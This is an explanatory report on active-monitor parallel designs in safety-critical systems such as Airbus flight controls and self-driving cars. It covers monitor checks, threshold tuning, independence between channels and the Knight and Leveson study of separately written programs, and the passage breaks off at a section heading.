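# Active-monitor parallel design: using an independent monitor to check an unreliable primary function

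## What is an active-monitor design, and what problem does it solve?

An active-monitor parallel design splits a safety-critical system into two elements that run side by side. One performs the function. The other checks it continuously, and cuts off its output or marks it invalid when it detects a problem. Aircraft designers adopted the pattern for complex functions whose correctness they could not fully demonstrate. Engineers who build cars, medical devices and robots use similar designs under other names.

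The flight controls of the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, are an example. Computers read the pilot's sidestick and move the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes each of these computers as two independent computers placed side by side only to make maintenance easier. A command channel calculates how far a surface should move and sends the order. A monitoring channel, with its own processor, memory, power supply and software, checks that the command channel is operating correctly. If their results differ significantly, relays open to disconnect the computer, and a standby computer that is already powered takes over almost immediately.

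In this report, the primary function is the element that does the useful work, and the monitor is the element that judges whether the primary function is behaving acceptably. On the A320, these are the command channel and the monitoring channel. The safe response is whatever the monitor triggers, which on the A320 is disconnection. In the simplest version of the pattern, nothing replaces the missing output, but Airbus added a replacement because an airliner cannot do without its elevators. A replacement that is well assured and simpler than the primary function is called a fallback.

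### Wrong output and missing output

A primary function can fail in two relevant ways. Erroneous function means it delivers a wrong value, or the right value at the wrong time. Loss of function means it delivers nothing, either because it has stopped or because the monitor has cut it off. The basic active-monitor pattern only turns erroneous function into loss of function, so it is worth using only where losing the output is less dangerous than delivering a wrong one.

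Losing a function altogether is often acceptable. In the early 1980s, digital flight controls on aircraft such as the Airbus A310 moved the slats, flaps and spoilers. Engineers generally classed a runaway of these surfaces as catastrophic, but Traverse and colleagues explain that losing the function was permissible because it gave the crew only a bearable amount of extra work. A monitor that just disconnects the function suits such a system well.

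An automatic landing system cannot always disconnect safely when it fails. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* describes the systems that wide-bodied jets of the early 1970s used to land in zero visibility. At 100 feet, the pilot broke off the landing and climbed away if the system could no longer survive another failure, so losing the system above that height did little more than delay the landing. Below 100 feet the aircraft was committed to landing, and for about 15 seconds a disconnection was itself a hazard. The DC-10 therefore carried two channels, each built from paired computers that disconnected on failure, so that if one channel dropped out, the other could continue the landing.

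*Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns* (Koopman, 2025), a lecture from a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University, groups redundant designs by purpose. Some detect faults so that the system fails silent, some keep the system running after a fault (fail-operational), and some isolate the parts that need high integrity from the parts that do not. Active-monitor designs detect faults and isolate the high-integrity parts. They do not improve availability and can reduce it, because every false alarm (an intervention when the primary function was behaving acceptably) removes a usable output.

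Erroneous function is also harder to detect than loss of function, because wrong numbers can look plausible, whereas missing output is easy to notice. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that loss is typically easier to detect in conventional complex systems, and they expect the same of systems that contain neural networks.

### Broken parts and mistaken designs

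Either kind of failure may result from a random hardware fault or a design fault. A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown, such as a short circuit or a mechanical rupture, and engineers presume that such faults occur independently in redundant copies. A design fault is a mistake in the requirements, the software or the hardware design. It is present in every copy from the start, but remains hidden until particular conditions expose it.

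Aviation rules treat physical failures and design errors differently. For physical failures, the manufacturer must show that any catastrophic combination is "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. For design errors, the rules require a stringent development process. Traverse and colleagues note that no clear requirement obliges a design to tolerate its own design faults, "except if the applicant wishes to reduce its development assurance effort". A monitor is one way to earn that reduction, which is much of the reason the pattern appeals to industry.

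An active monitor with its own processor and power supply is a strong defence against random hardware faults. It can also catch design faults, but only those it does not share. In the Airbus pair, the two channels run different software on hardware of basically the same design, so the monitor can catch a software error in the command channel, but a flaw in the hardware design could affect both channels. Airbus dealt with that by fitting each aircraft with two types of computer, which on the A380 have different processors as well as different software.

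### The pattern among its alternatives

The name "active-monitor parallel design" comes from ARP 4754, a guideline for developing civil aircraft systems that the standards body SAE International first issued in 1996. Fenn and colleagues give its list of five architectural patterns:

- partitioned design
- dissimilar, independent designs implementing an aircraft-level function
- dissimilar designs implementing an aircraft-level function
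- active-monitor parallel design
- backup parallel design

In *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, a presentation on revising the guideline, Boeing engineer Beland (2008) conceded that the 1996 text did not clearly distinguish loss of a function from erroneous output, and that the distinction was only "between the lines" of a table. Engineers also had trouble telling "independence" from "dissimilarity", which is the difference between two of the list's five entries. Revision A, published in 2010, replaced the table of patterns with general rules for assigning levels of rigour. The current edition is SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). The old pattern names remain in use because they are convenient.

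A single-channel design has no active monitor, so one element does everything and safety depends entirely on it. This can work if the element is simple enough, but few modern flight functions are. It worked for the guidance computers in the Apollo command and lunar modules, which had no duplicates. Their designers built all the digital logic from one type of circuit, and Lala and Harper report no recorded permanent failures in over 100,000 hours of operation.

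A backup parallel design protects against loss of function by keeping a second element ready to take over. The primary function must detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. If it sends out wrong values without detecting the error, it stays in control and the backup never takes over. The Space Shuttle avoided this dependence on self-diagnosis by leaving the switch to the crew. Four identical computers flew the vehicle, and the crew could manually transfer control to a fifth, which carried independently written software.

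Majority voting, which is not named among the five patterns, runs three or more channels on the same task and rejects the result that disagrees with the majority. Unlike a pair of channels, this arrangement can identify the faulty channel and keep operating. A disagreement between only two channels doesn't show which one is wrong, so the prudent response is to disconnect both.

Voting among redundant channels works well when their faults are independent. If each of three channels fails with probability *p* in a given hour, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about 3*p*². With *p* at one in ten thousand, this is about three in a hundred million. But if all three run the same software, a design fault that appears with probability *q* makes them agree on the same wrong answer. The total is then roughly 3*p*² + *q*, and adding more copies does not reduce *q*. Lala and Harper judged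 that redundancy offers "little if any assistance" against such common-cause failures, which had by then become the dominant cause of failure in correctly designed redundant computers. A monitor that works differently from the primary function may catch a fault that identical copies would all miss.

In practice, designers mix these patterns. Fenn and colleagues report that industry soon found the simple forms impractical on their own. Designers commonly have an active monitor switch to a backup, because the monitor can detect a failure but can't keep the function available, and the backup has no way to detect the failure itself.

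### The bargain

A development assurance level (DAL) specifies how rigorously developers must find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation of an aircraft function or item. Levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would have no effect on safety. A level describes the development work and is not a failure rate. Beland complained that engineers had often linked the two improperly.

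Developing a large, complicated function to level A is very expensive and sometimes unaffordable. The active-monitor pattern avoids this by applying the greatest rigour to the monitor and less to the function it checks. In the typical allocation that Fenn and colleagues cite, the monitor is at level A and the complex function is at level C. This approach assumes that a simple monitor can be examined far more thoroughly than the complex function.

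Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) illustrates why the premise can hold. It uses the example of a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one, bubble sort. The fast program runs first, with a time limit. A small verified routine then checks that each item in the result is in order relative to the one before. For a list of *n* items, this takes *n* − 1 comparisons, regardless of how the fast program sorts. If the result is out of order or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

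In Sha's example, a faulty program could pass the order check by returning a correctly ordered list of the wrong items. The verified routine therefore also allows the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or alter them. With both safeguards, the system always sorts correctly, even if a person does the rearranging instead of a program. Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

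Sorting is easy to monitor because a correct answer is easy to recognise. The "certified control" project for self-driving cars at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, also relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. For many control tasks, though, no check can establish that a command is correct. Sha instead has the monitor check whether the command would leave the system in a state that is still stable. The pattern is practical largely because the monitor has to judge only whether a command is safe, not whether it is correct. It rejects a command that might not keep the system stable and lets any other command through, even a wrong one.

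Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, also point out that when the safety check treats the primary function as a black box, verifying the check gets no harder as the primary function grows, and developers need not repeat that verification each time they change the primary function. They still want some level of confidence in the primary function.

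Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, observe that a simple monitor usually treats some safe behaviour as unsafe. For example, a vehicle's monitor might require a wide margin around every obstacle because that is easy to compute, and then block the vehicle from entering an alley only slightly wider than itself. Designers can refine the monitor until it allows this, but each refinement adds complexity that needs the most rigorous treatment, which reduces the advantage of the design.

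Hobbs and colleagues advise against this kind of monitor when a simple controller would meet the requirements or when the primary function can be exhaustively verified. The extra hardware and software can also fail, and they add to the cost and the testing.

### Other names

Different industries arrived at this arrangement separately, and their names for it stress different features.

| Name | Usual setting | How it differs |
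|---|---|---|
| Command/monitor | Airliner flight controls | Two channels with different software form one computer, and a significant disagreement disconnects it |
| Monitor/actuator | Car and other embedded electronics | The "actuator" is the processor that computes a command such as throttle angle; a separate chip checks the command and can reset that processor |
| Doer/checker | Autonomous vehicles | The checker carries the safety burden, so the doer can be of low integrity |
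| Simplex | Control software | A simple trusted controller is part of the design, and the test is whether the system would remain stable |
| Runtime assurance | Aircraft autonomy and robotics | The broadest term: the safety mechanism may switch to a fallback or only adjust the command |

To test whether the doer in a doer/checker design is safety-relevant, Koopman, Kane and Black ask engineers to assume that it is malicious, knows every detail of the design and tries to compromise safety in the worst way possible. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-relevant and needs a correspondingly high level of integrity.

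Simplex and runtime assurance add to the plain active-monitor pattern a backup that can take over. Fenn and colleagues therefore class runtime assurance as a variant of the active-monitor and backup patterns combined. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two types of backup controller: recovery controllers, which step in during an emergency and return control as soon as possible, and reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task. The F-16 fighter's ground-collision avoidance system uses a recovery controller, and a human pilot usually performs the primary function.

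Nuclear power stations use a more distantly related design. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian regulation requires complete separation between a plant's safety systems and its control systems, and as much isolation as possible among the safety systems themselves. A reactor's shutdown system monitors the reactor rather than the control system's commands, and shuts the reactor down when temperature, pressure or power passes a limit, whatever the cause.

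## How does a monitor detect a fault, and what happens next?

A monitor can act only on what it measures, so its value depends on its checks. The simplest check is a timer that runs out when a program stops, while the most ambitious checks test the behaviour of the whole aircraft or vehicle. Stronger checks catch more kinds of fault, but they need more sensors and computation. Many of them also compare two quantities that never agree exactly, so designers must decide how large a disagreement to tolerate and for how long.

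### The kinds of check

A watchdog timer is a counter that the program must reset at regular intervals. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the resets stop, the counter runs out, and the hardware restarts or disconnects the computer. A watchdog detects late or missing output, but not wrong output, because a program that computes wrong results on schedule still resets the timer. Each channel of an Airbus flight-control computer has its own watchdog. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes a further check that the program executes its steps in the right order.

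A range check compares a value with fixed limits. If a position sensor delivers between 0.5 and 4.5 volts in normal use, a reading of zero or five volts points to a broken wire or a short circuit. But any wrong value inside the limits passes the check. For example, a command for 20 degrees of elevator may be within range even in high-speed cruise, where it could overload the structure.

A rate check limits how fast a value may change. If a control surface can move no faster than 30 degrees a second, its position can't change by more than 0.6 degrees in 20 milliseconds, so a jump of 5 degrees between two readings that far apart must be an error. This check catches sudden faults that stay within range. It misses slow drift and frozen signals, and a frozen signal passes the range check too.

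A plausibility check uses a different measurement to test whether a value makes sense. When an Airbus has only one inertial unit left to supply its pitch rate, the computers calculate the vertical acceleration that pitch rate should produce and compare it with readings from separate accelerometers. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, gives an example from collision avoidance. Aircraft broadcast their positions over ADS-B, a radio system that is precise but open to spoofing. The standard for systems that keep drones clear of other traffic therefore requires confirmation from a second sensor, which interrogates the other aircraft and measures its reply. The distances from the two sources must agree within a quarter of a nautical mile and the altitudes within 200 feet, and the system must repeat the check every ten seconds.

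Plausibility checks catch wrong values that look normal in isolation, but they miss any error smaller than the combined inaccuracy of the two sources. In the drone standard, the tolerance on bearing is 0.8 degrees for an aircraft 14 nautical miles away and 14 degrees at one mile, because the same position error covers a wider angle at close range. The checks also miss errors common to both sources, such as an error in the other aircraft's altimeter, which usually supplies both altitudes. A more recent, related method flags unfamiliar inputs to a neural network.

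Recomputing the output is more demanding. The monitor calculates the command itself and trips if the two answers differ by more than a threshold. This catches wrong commands that are within range, change smoothly and look plausible, but it misses errors common to both calculations. As Hübener, Arnold and colleagues point out in *Validation Activities for Flight Control Law Monitors*, both channels in a typical flight-control computer implement the same requirements. A mistaken requirement can therefore produce two matching wrong answers.

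The same team tried to close that gap by comparing the normal control law, which turns stick movements into surface commands, with the aircraft's much simpler backup law. Because the two laws differ by design, the comparison had to allow elevator disagreements of up to 1.1 degrees in cruise and 9 degrees on a slow approach. It also had to stop whenever the normal law was applying its protections against extreme manoeuvres, because these protections change the commands drastically.

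The broadest check measures how the controlled system behaves, regardless of what the computers have commanded. One of the team's checks trips if the aircraft banks more than 70 degrees, and another if it rolls faster than 6 degrees a second when the pilot has not asked for any roll. These checks can catch a harmful fault of any origin, including a mistaken requirement, because they test the result. However, they trip only after the aircraft has started moving abnormally, unless the monitor predicts its motion. They also can't easily distinguish a faulty computer from a gust of wind, which can roll the aircraft just as fast.

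### What the checks caught in simulation

*Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor* (Hübener, Luckner and Weber, 2024) tested 24 of these checks on a simulated regional jet, for a project launched by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The evaluation included 857 tests with an injected fault and 1,348 without one. Most of the injected faults were runaways, in which a command drives a control surface away from where it should be. Comparing commands detected these much sooner than waiting for the aircraft to exceed a limit.

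The checks ranked differently in strength for other faults. When the aileron command froze, the only effective check was one that required a roll rate of at least 3.4 degrees a second whenever the pilot moved the stick more than halfway. In another test, the engineers reversed a sign in the overspeed protection, which should raise the nose to slow the aircraft down. The check written specifically for that protection failed to detect the effects, but simple limits on airspeed and pitch angle did detect them, and the combined monitor detected the fault every time.

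The monitor did worst when the pitch protection activated by mistake. The aircraft then stopped responding to the pilot's pitch commands but kept flying steadily, within every limit, and the 24 checks together detected the fault in only 37.5% of tests. A tighter threshold on the elevator comparison would have improved detection but caused many more false alarms.

*Flight control laws and air data monitors* (Ziehm, 2024), the project's final report, concluded that a set of eleven checks could replace all 24. That conclusion depends on the list of faults, which the engineers had to devise themselves because a survey of accidents and incidents had found no documented case that stemmed directly from an error in the development of flight control laws. They also assumed that every sensor input was correct and that the backup law contained no errors. The results are good evidence that different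 checks catch different faults, but weaker evidence about how many real design errors a monitor would catch.

### From fault to safe state in an Airbus computer

Airbus combines several kinds of check in each flight-control computer. For example, a memory fault on an A340-600 could corrupt the command channel of PRIM1, the primary computer that normally moves the elevators, and cause it to command the nose down. The monitoring channel would keep working because it has separate electronics on the other side of a bulkhead. Briere and colleagues note that writing different software for each channel on the A320 produced four packages across two types of computer, when one package would have been enough to perform the function.

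The monitoring channel calculates its own command and compares it with the command channel's. It also calculates where the elevators should be and compares that with their actual position, using dedicated sensors where necessary. The elevators have extra sensors on their servo valves, which meter hydraulic fluid to the actuators. A valve must move before the surface can, so these sensors give an earlier warning.

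Once the disagreement has lasted long enough, relays open and cut the computer's outputs. Either channel can open them. The monitoring channel also puts the actuator into standby by switching off a solenoid valve on it. The command channel drives only the servo valve, so a runaway command can't by itself keep the actuator working. In standby, the actuator damps the surface to prevent flutter, a destructive vibration, while a second actuator takes over moving the surface. If the fault is in the actuator rather than the computer, the system can shut down the actuator alone.

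A working computer continuously transmits signals that mark it as healthy. These signals stop at the same time as its outputs, which cues the standby computer, PRIM2, to take control of the elevators. The handover is almost instant, with little or no jerk. PRIM2 uses different actuators on different hydraulic circuits, blue instead of green on the left elevator and yellow instead of green on the right. If PRIM2 also fails, control can pass to SEC1, one of the simpler secondary computers.

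Four computers can control the aircraft in pitch, and Traverse and colleagues report that one is enough to fly it. Three would meet the safety objectives. Airbus fitted the fourth so that an airline could let an aircraft depart with one computer out of order.

This sequence depends on a working monitoring channel. If that channel fails passively, the failure has no effect until the command channel also fails, and then nothing stops the runaway. The computers therefore test themselves when the aircraft powers up, which is at least once a day. Standby computers stay powered so that dormant faults show up before the computers are needed.

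### Thresholds and confirmation time

Two healthy channels rarely produce identical outputs. Their sensors have slightly different errors, mechanics can set up the linkages only to within a tolerance, and the two processors don't sample at the same moment. If a surface is moving at 30 degrees per second and one channel reads its position 10 milliseconds after the other, the readings differ by 0.3 degrees even though nothing is wrong.

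The monitor therefore trips only if the difference exceeds a threshold and stays above it for a set confirmation time. Briere and colleagues write that both settings must be "wide" enough to avoid unwanted disconnections and "tight" enough that the aircraft can tolerate whatever goes undetected. Some errors will always be too small or too brief to trip the monitor, so Airbus engineers assess how those errors would affect the aircraft's handling and the loads on its structure.

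A worked example shows what confirmation buys. Suppose a monitor takes a sample every 20 milliseconds, or 180,000 samples an hour, and noise pushes the difference over the threshold in one sample out of a thousand. If a single sample is enough to trip the monitor, it produces about 180 false trips an hour. If it must see several exceedances in a row, and each is independent of the last, the rate drops very quickly:

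| Exceedances required in a row | Confirmation time | False trips per hour | Travel at 30 degrees a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 180 | 0.6 degrees |
| 3 | 60 ms | about 0.0002 | 1.8 degrees |
| 5 | 100 ms | about 0.0000000002 | 3 degrees |

A runaway surface keeps moving while the monitor confirms the fault. Waiting for five samples almost eliminates false trips, but the surface moves 3 degrees before the monitor reacts.

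This arithmetic assumes that exceedances are independent, but real disturbances persist from one sample to the next. Suppose that the same 180 exceedances occur each hour, but half of them are followed immediately by another. They then arrive in about 90 bursts, and one burst in 16 lasts for five samples or more. The monitor therefore trips falsely five or six times an hour instead of almost never.

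A lasting disturbance can trip a check falsely even when the check has a confirmation time. On a simulated jet, Hübener and colleagues added confirmation times to the checks that look for unexpected movement when the pilot's hands are off the stick, but in the severest gusts two of those checks still tripped falsely in 22% of tests. An aircraft meets a gust of that strength about once in 70,000 flight hours, so each check would trip falsely about three times in a million hours from this cause alone. Ziehm gives the project's targets as one false trip in ten million hours for a good check and one in a hundred thousand for an acceptable one, a standard relaxed for a feasibility study. The two checks were therefore acceptable but not good.

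Longer confirmation times would not necessarily have been better, since the existing ones were already causing the monitor to miss faults. These checks worked only within the normal range of flight conditions, and most faults had pushed the aircraft out of that range before the confirmation time ran out. Hübener's team suggested adding a separate function to detect severe gusts, or a warning that lets the pilot, who would know whether the aircraft had just hit a gust, decide whether to switch to the simpler law.

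How a monitor counts samples over its threshold also affects which faults it detects. *Monitor performance analysis* (2019), a US patent that uses an aircraft hydraulic system as its example, describes a counter that rises by one for each sample over the threshold and falls by one for each sample under it. A fault that exceeds the threshold in two of every three samples never produces three exceedances in a row, but it still raises this counter over time.

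False alarms cause problems even when they don't endanger the aircraft. Airbus prefers continuous monitoring in flight to periodic tests in the hangar because it leaves fewer hidden faults when an aircraft departs. Traverse and colleagues admit that continuous monitoring can burden airlines when a monitor is too "talkative", and that it has been difficult to fine-tune all the detection mechanisms before an aircraft enters service.

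### The detection-time budget and ARP 6539

There must be enough time before a fault becomes dangerous for the monitor to sample and confirm it, for relays and valves to open, and for whatever takes over to complete the recovery. The engineers on Ziehm's project assumed that the aircraft could recover if the monitor tripped at least two seconds before a catastrophic condition. The available time can be much shorter where the danger is structural. According to *Airbus Efforts Towards Advanced Fault Diagnosis for Flight Control System Actuators*, stricter design limits on structural loads mean that monitors must detect smaller movements in less time.

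SAE International's *Validation and Verification Process Steps for Monitors Development in Complex Flight Control* (2017), or ARP 6539, is a recommended practice for developing and approving monitoring algorithms in complex flight-control and related systems. SAE reaffirmed it in 2022. According to Torens and colleagues, its core is a monitor performance analysis, which identifies the parameters that a monitor's specification should contain. The monitor should be robust against false alarms, which the industry calls nuisance trips, and its design should account for the time taken to confirm and react to a fault.

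The 2019 patent sets out one way to carry out an analysis of this kind. Engineers start from two boundaries. The must-not-trip condition is the most extreme value that the system can reach in normal service, allowing for wear, weather and brief transients. The not-to-exceed condition is the value at which harm begins. They then work back from the harmful value by subtracting however much the fault can grow during confirmation and reaction, which gives the must-trip condition. Finally they narrow the gap from both ends to allow for measurement error:

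- highest usable threshold = must-trip condition − measurement error
- lowest usable threshold = must-not-trip condition + measurement error

In a hypothetical example, a surface's position error becomes dangerous at 8 degrees, and a runaway moves the surface at 30 degrees a second. The two channels can normally disagree by up to 1 degree, and the measurement error is half a degree. The surface travels 3 degrees during the five samples needed to confirm a fault and another 1.5 during the 50-millisecond reaction time, so the must-trip condition is 8 − 3 − 1.5, or 3.5 degrees. Allowing for measurement error at both ends, the threshold must lie between 1.5 and 3 degrees. The patent recommends a value near the middle of this range, here 2.25 degrees, so that the margins against missed faults and false alarms are about equal. A threshold of 4.5 degrees, the midpoint between 1 and 8, would trip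 the monitor far too late.

A longer confirmation time narrows this range. With seven samples, the usable thresholds run only from 1.5 to 1.8 degrees, and with eight there are none. Tuning then can't produce a monitor that is both safe and quiet. The remaining options are better sensors, a faster reaction, a slower actuator or a change to the requirements, so engineers following the patent's procedure return to the design when they can't find positive margins.

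### When two correct channels disagree

In a self-driving car, two healthy channels differ by much more than a fraction of a degree. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević study a design in which a commander plans the car's path and a simpler monitor uses its own sensor data to map the free space around the car. A checker forwards the planned path only if it lies entirely within that free space.

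Both channels can be working properly and still disagree. They may use different sensors and algorithms, and their clocks may be slightly out of step. The monitor is also simpler by design, so it may draw a cruder and larger outline around an obstacle. The monitor then rejects a path that crosses this outline, even if the path safely avoids the real obstacle. If the car responds by braking hard in ordinary traffic, the driver behind may run into it, so the false alarm is itself a hazard. A longer confirmation time would not help, because the outline would still be too large.

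The paper proposes preventing this disagreement by having the monitor send its free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that both channels mark as free. Merging the two maps can only remove free space from the commander's map, so a faulty monitor can't lead a healthy commander into an obstacle that the commander has detected. The ride may become less comfortable, because the commander has to plan around the monitor's cruder outlines. In the paper's illustration, the car moves to the far left lane because the merged map shows the other three as occupied.

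Mehmed and colleagues then used a model checker, a program that searches for violations of a stated property, to compare this design with an ideal system that never fails. They proved the result by *k*-induction, which first shows that the property holds for the first *k* states of any run, and then that any *k* consecutive states that satisfy it are always followed by another that does. The proof assumes that the commander and the monitor's mapping unit are never faulty at the same time, and that a faulty checker goes silent.

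Without the exchange of maps, the proof had to assume that the checker accepts every path from a healthy commander whenever the monitor is also healthy. Mehmed and colleagues concede that this is hard to achieve in practice. With the exchange, they could drop this assumption and prove that the checker never blocks a healthy commander unless something in the monitor has failed. They also found a case they describe as not so obvious, in which a faulty commander produces a path that differs from the ideal one but is still good enough for the checker to accept. An expert needed less than a month to build the model and the proof, and the computer verified the properties in seconds.

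The proof covers the design's logic and treats paths and free space as abstract objects with no geometry. It assumes that when both channels are healthy, the space they agree on always contains a usable path. That depends on how crude the monitor's outlines are and how narrow the road is. In the narrow alley that Koopman, Kane and Black describe, the monitor's margins would leave no path. The exchange would then prevent the commander from submitting a plan that gets rejected, but the car would still have to stop.

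## What does the monitor's independence require?

The proof for the self-driving car assumed that the commander and the monitor's mapping unit are never faulty at the same time. Every active-monitor design relies on some version of this assumption. Engineers call the property independence, which means that no single cause can both make the primary function fail dangerously and blind or disable the monitor.

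The monitor must be independent in two ways. First, a fault inside the primary function must not be able to disable the monitor. Engineers can largely check this from the design by tracing power lines, reset wires and shared memory. Second, the primary function and the monitor must not make errors on the same occasions. This is much harder to show, because two working computers with no electrical connection can still make the same mistake.

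### Keeping the monitor able to act

The aviation software standard DO-178B (1992) required that the monitor and its protective mechanism not be "rendered inoperative by the same failure condition that causes the hazard". *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014), a guide for designers of embedded computers, quotes this condition. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, still includes safety monitoring among its recognised architectures. For cars, the two channels must "provide truly independent detection and reaction to errors", according to guidance from the British motor-industry group MISRA.

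The word "inoperative" doesn't cover a monitor that is working correctly but may miss a fault because it reads the same false sensor value as the primary function. MISRA's wording covers this case better because it calls for independent detection as well as independent reaction.

The 2014 guide says that the monitor must run on a separate chip or other isolated hardware, and that it must be able to make the system safe without any help from the primary function. For example, if a car's throttle computer gets stuck with the throttle open, the monitor can't restart it by sending a message, because the stuck program never reads the message. The monitor needs its own wire to the computer's reset pin. The primary function must also be unable to block the reset, even if a software defect makes it act exactly as a saboteur would.

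This arrangement costs a second chip and some wiring.

### The causes they might share

A shared power supply is the most obvious common cause of failure. If its voltage sags, the primary function may miscalculate just as the monitor stops working. Separate supplies prevent this but add parts, wiring and weight. A cheaper, partial measure is a relay that needs power from the monitor to stay closed. If the monitor dies, the relay opens and disconnects the primary function, so it doesn't run unmonitored.

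Two programs on one processor share all of that chip's faults, and separate processors of the same type share that type's design errors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing used different types of processor in the 777's redundant channels, as Airbus had done on its aircraft. Each extra type needs its own compiler, test equipment and spare parts.

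If the monitor shares memory with the primary function, a stray write by the primary function could change one of the monitor's thresholds, leaving the monitor running with a limit that never trips. Separate memory prevents this. Memory protection on a single chip is cheaper and blocks most stray writes, but then both the monitor and the primary function depend on the protection circuit.

A watchdog timer can miss a timing fault if it shares a clock with the program it monitors. If the clock runs at half speed, the program takes twice as long to finish each cycle, but the watchdog also counts at half speed and doesn't detect the delay. A second oscillator is a cheap fix, but the two channels then sample at slightly different moments, so the monitor needs wider thresholds or longer confirmation times.

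Loose timing can also help a system tolerate software failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The computers tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of those failures occurred only in particular internal states that the two machines did not reach at the same time.

Sensors are harder to make independent. A second sensor of the same type protects against a broken sensor, but not against fog, ice or glare that affects both. Nuclear engineers therefore base protection channels on different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. *Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, describes a self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and a lidar, which uses laser light. With only two measurements,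 the cart could not take a majority vote, so its engineers trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check. Such a pair adds the price of a second sensor, and the readings disagree more often even when both sensors are working properly, because the two have different errors.

Even separate sensors may feed a shared circuit. Many chips have only one analogue-to-digital converter, which turns sensor voltages into numbers, because the converter takes up a lot of space. A companion post to *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* gives the example of a car with two sensors on its accelerator pedal. If both signals pass through one faulty converter, it may produce two matching readings, both within the normal range, that indicate the pedal is fully pressed.

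The remedy is to put a converter on each of two chips, both of which must compare both readings. If only one chip made the comparison, that chip could misread its own sensor and also wrongly report a match. The system should continue only while both chips find the readings consistent. The chips also need electrical isolation so that a fault in one can't travel along a shared input line and corrupt the other's reading.

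Software that processes the readings can be another shared cause of failure. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2011) cites the 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in which a flawed filter for sensor data had no diverse backup.

### Causes in the design work

To catch software design faults, the monitor has to run a different program from the primary function. The Gothenburg railway did this for its signals, which turned red whenever the two programs disagreed. Writing a second program roughly doubles the cost of coding. Testing may cost less than double, because engineers can compare the two programs' outputs on many inputs without working out the right answers by hand. But comparing outputs can't reveal an error that both programs make.

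For a long time, cost was a main objection to writing extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of one specification because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce.

Development tools can put the same error into two different programs, for example through a compiler bug. Using a different language or compiler for each program reduces the risk, and Bloomfield and colleagues likewise recommend using different software platforms to train neural networks. The developer then has to learn, test and maintain two sets of tools.

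Separate teams are supposed to bring different habits and assumptions to the work. Managers usually forbid direct contact between them, but some information still passes indirectly. For instance, if one team finds an error in the specification, both teams receive the correction.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing rejected separately written software for the 777 because it decided that keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important way to find mistakes in the requirements, so separating teams to make coding errors more independent may leave more requirement errors in place.

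A mistaken requirement is the hardest shared cause of failure to separate, since the monitor and the primary function must serve the same purpose. One approach is to have different people write two specifications and then compare them. Ramamoorthy and colleagues did this in a formal language, using mathematical methods to find and repair inconsistencies before anyone wrote a program. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in three languages, but one person wrote all three. Knight and Leveson observed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that these specifications were independent only in syntax. An independent second specification requires a second analysis of the problem, which takes expert time.

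### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Advocates of N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and votes on their results, assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently. Some argued that each version therefore did not need to be as reliable as a program running alone. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independent failure directly in a 1986 study.

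Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each program to avoid filtering out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had already tested extensively.

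Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst handled 99% of the inputs correctly. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. At their individual failure rates, programs that failed independently would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Failures shared by two programs matter most for an active monitor. The published counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests and that an average pair failed together about 13 times. If one program had monitored another by comparing results, its coverage (the share of the other's failures that it detected) would have averaged at least 98%. Coverage might have been higher, because two programs that fail on the same test still disagree if their wrong results differ. If the programs had failed independently, coverage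 would have averaged 99.95%.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the Irvine program had been monitoring the Virginia one, it might have caught none of those failures.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Some were simple oversights. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the oversight to a poor grasp of geometry rather than to the specification. They also suggested that testing tends to remove one-off slips and leave the mistakes that many people make.

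### The dispute over the experiment

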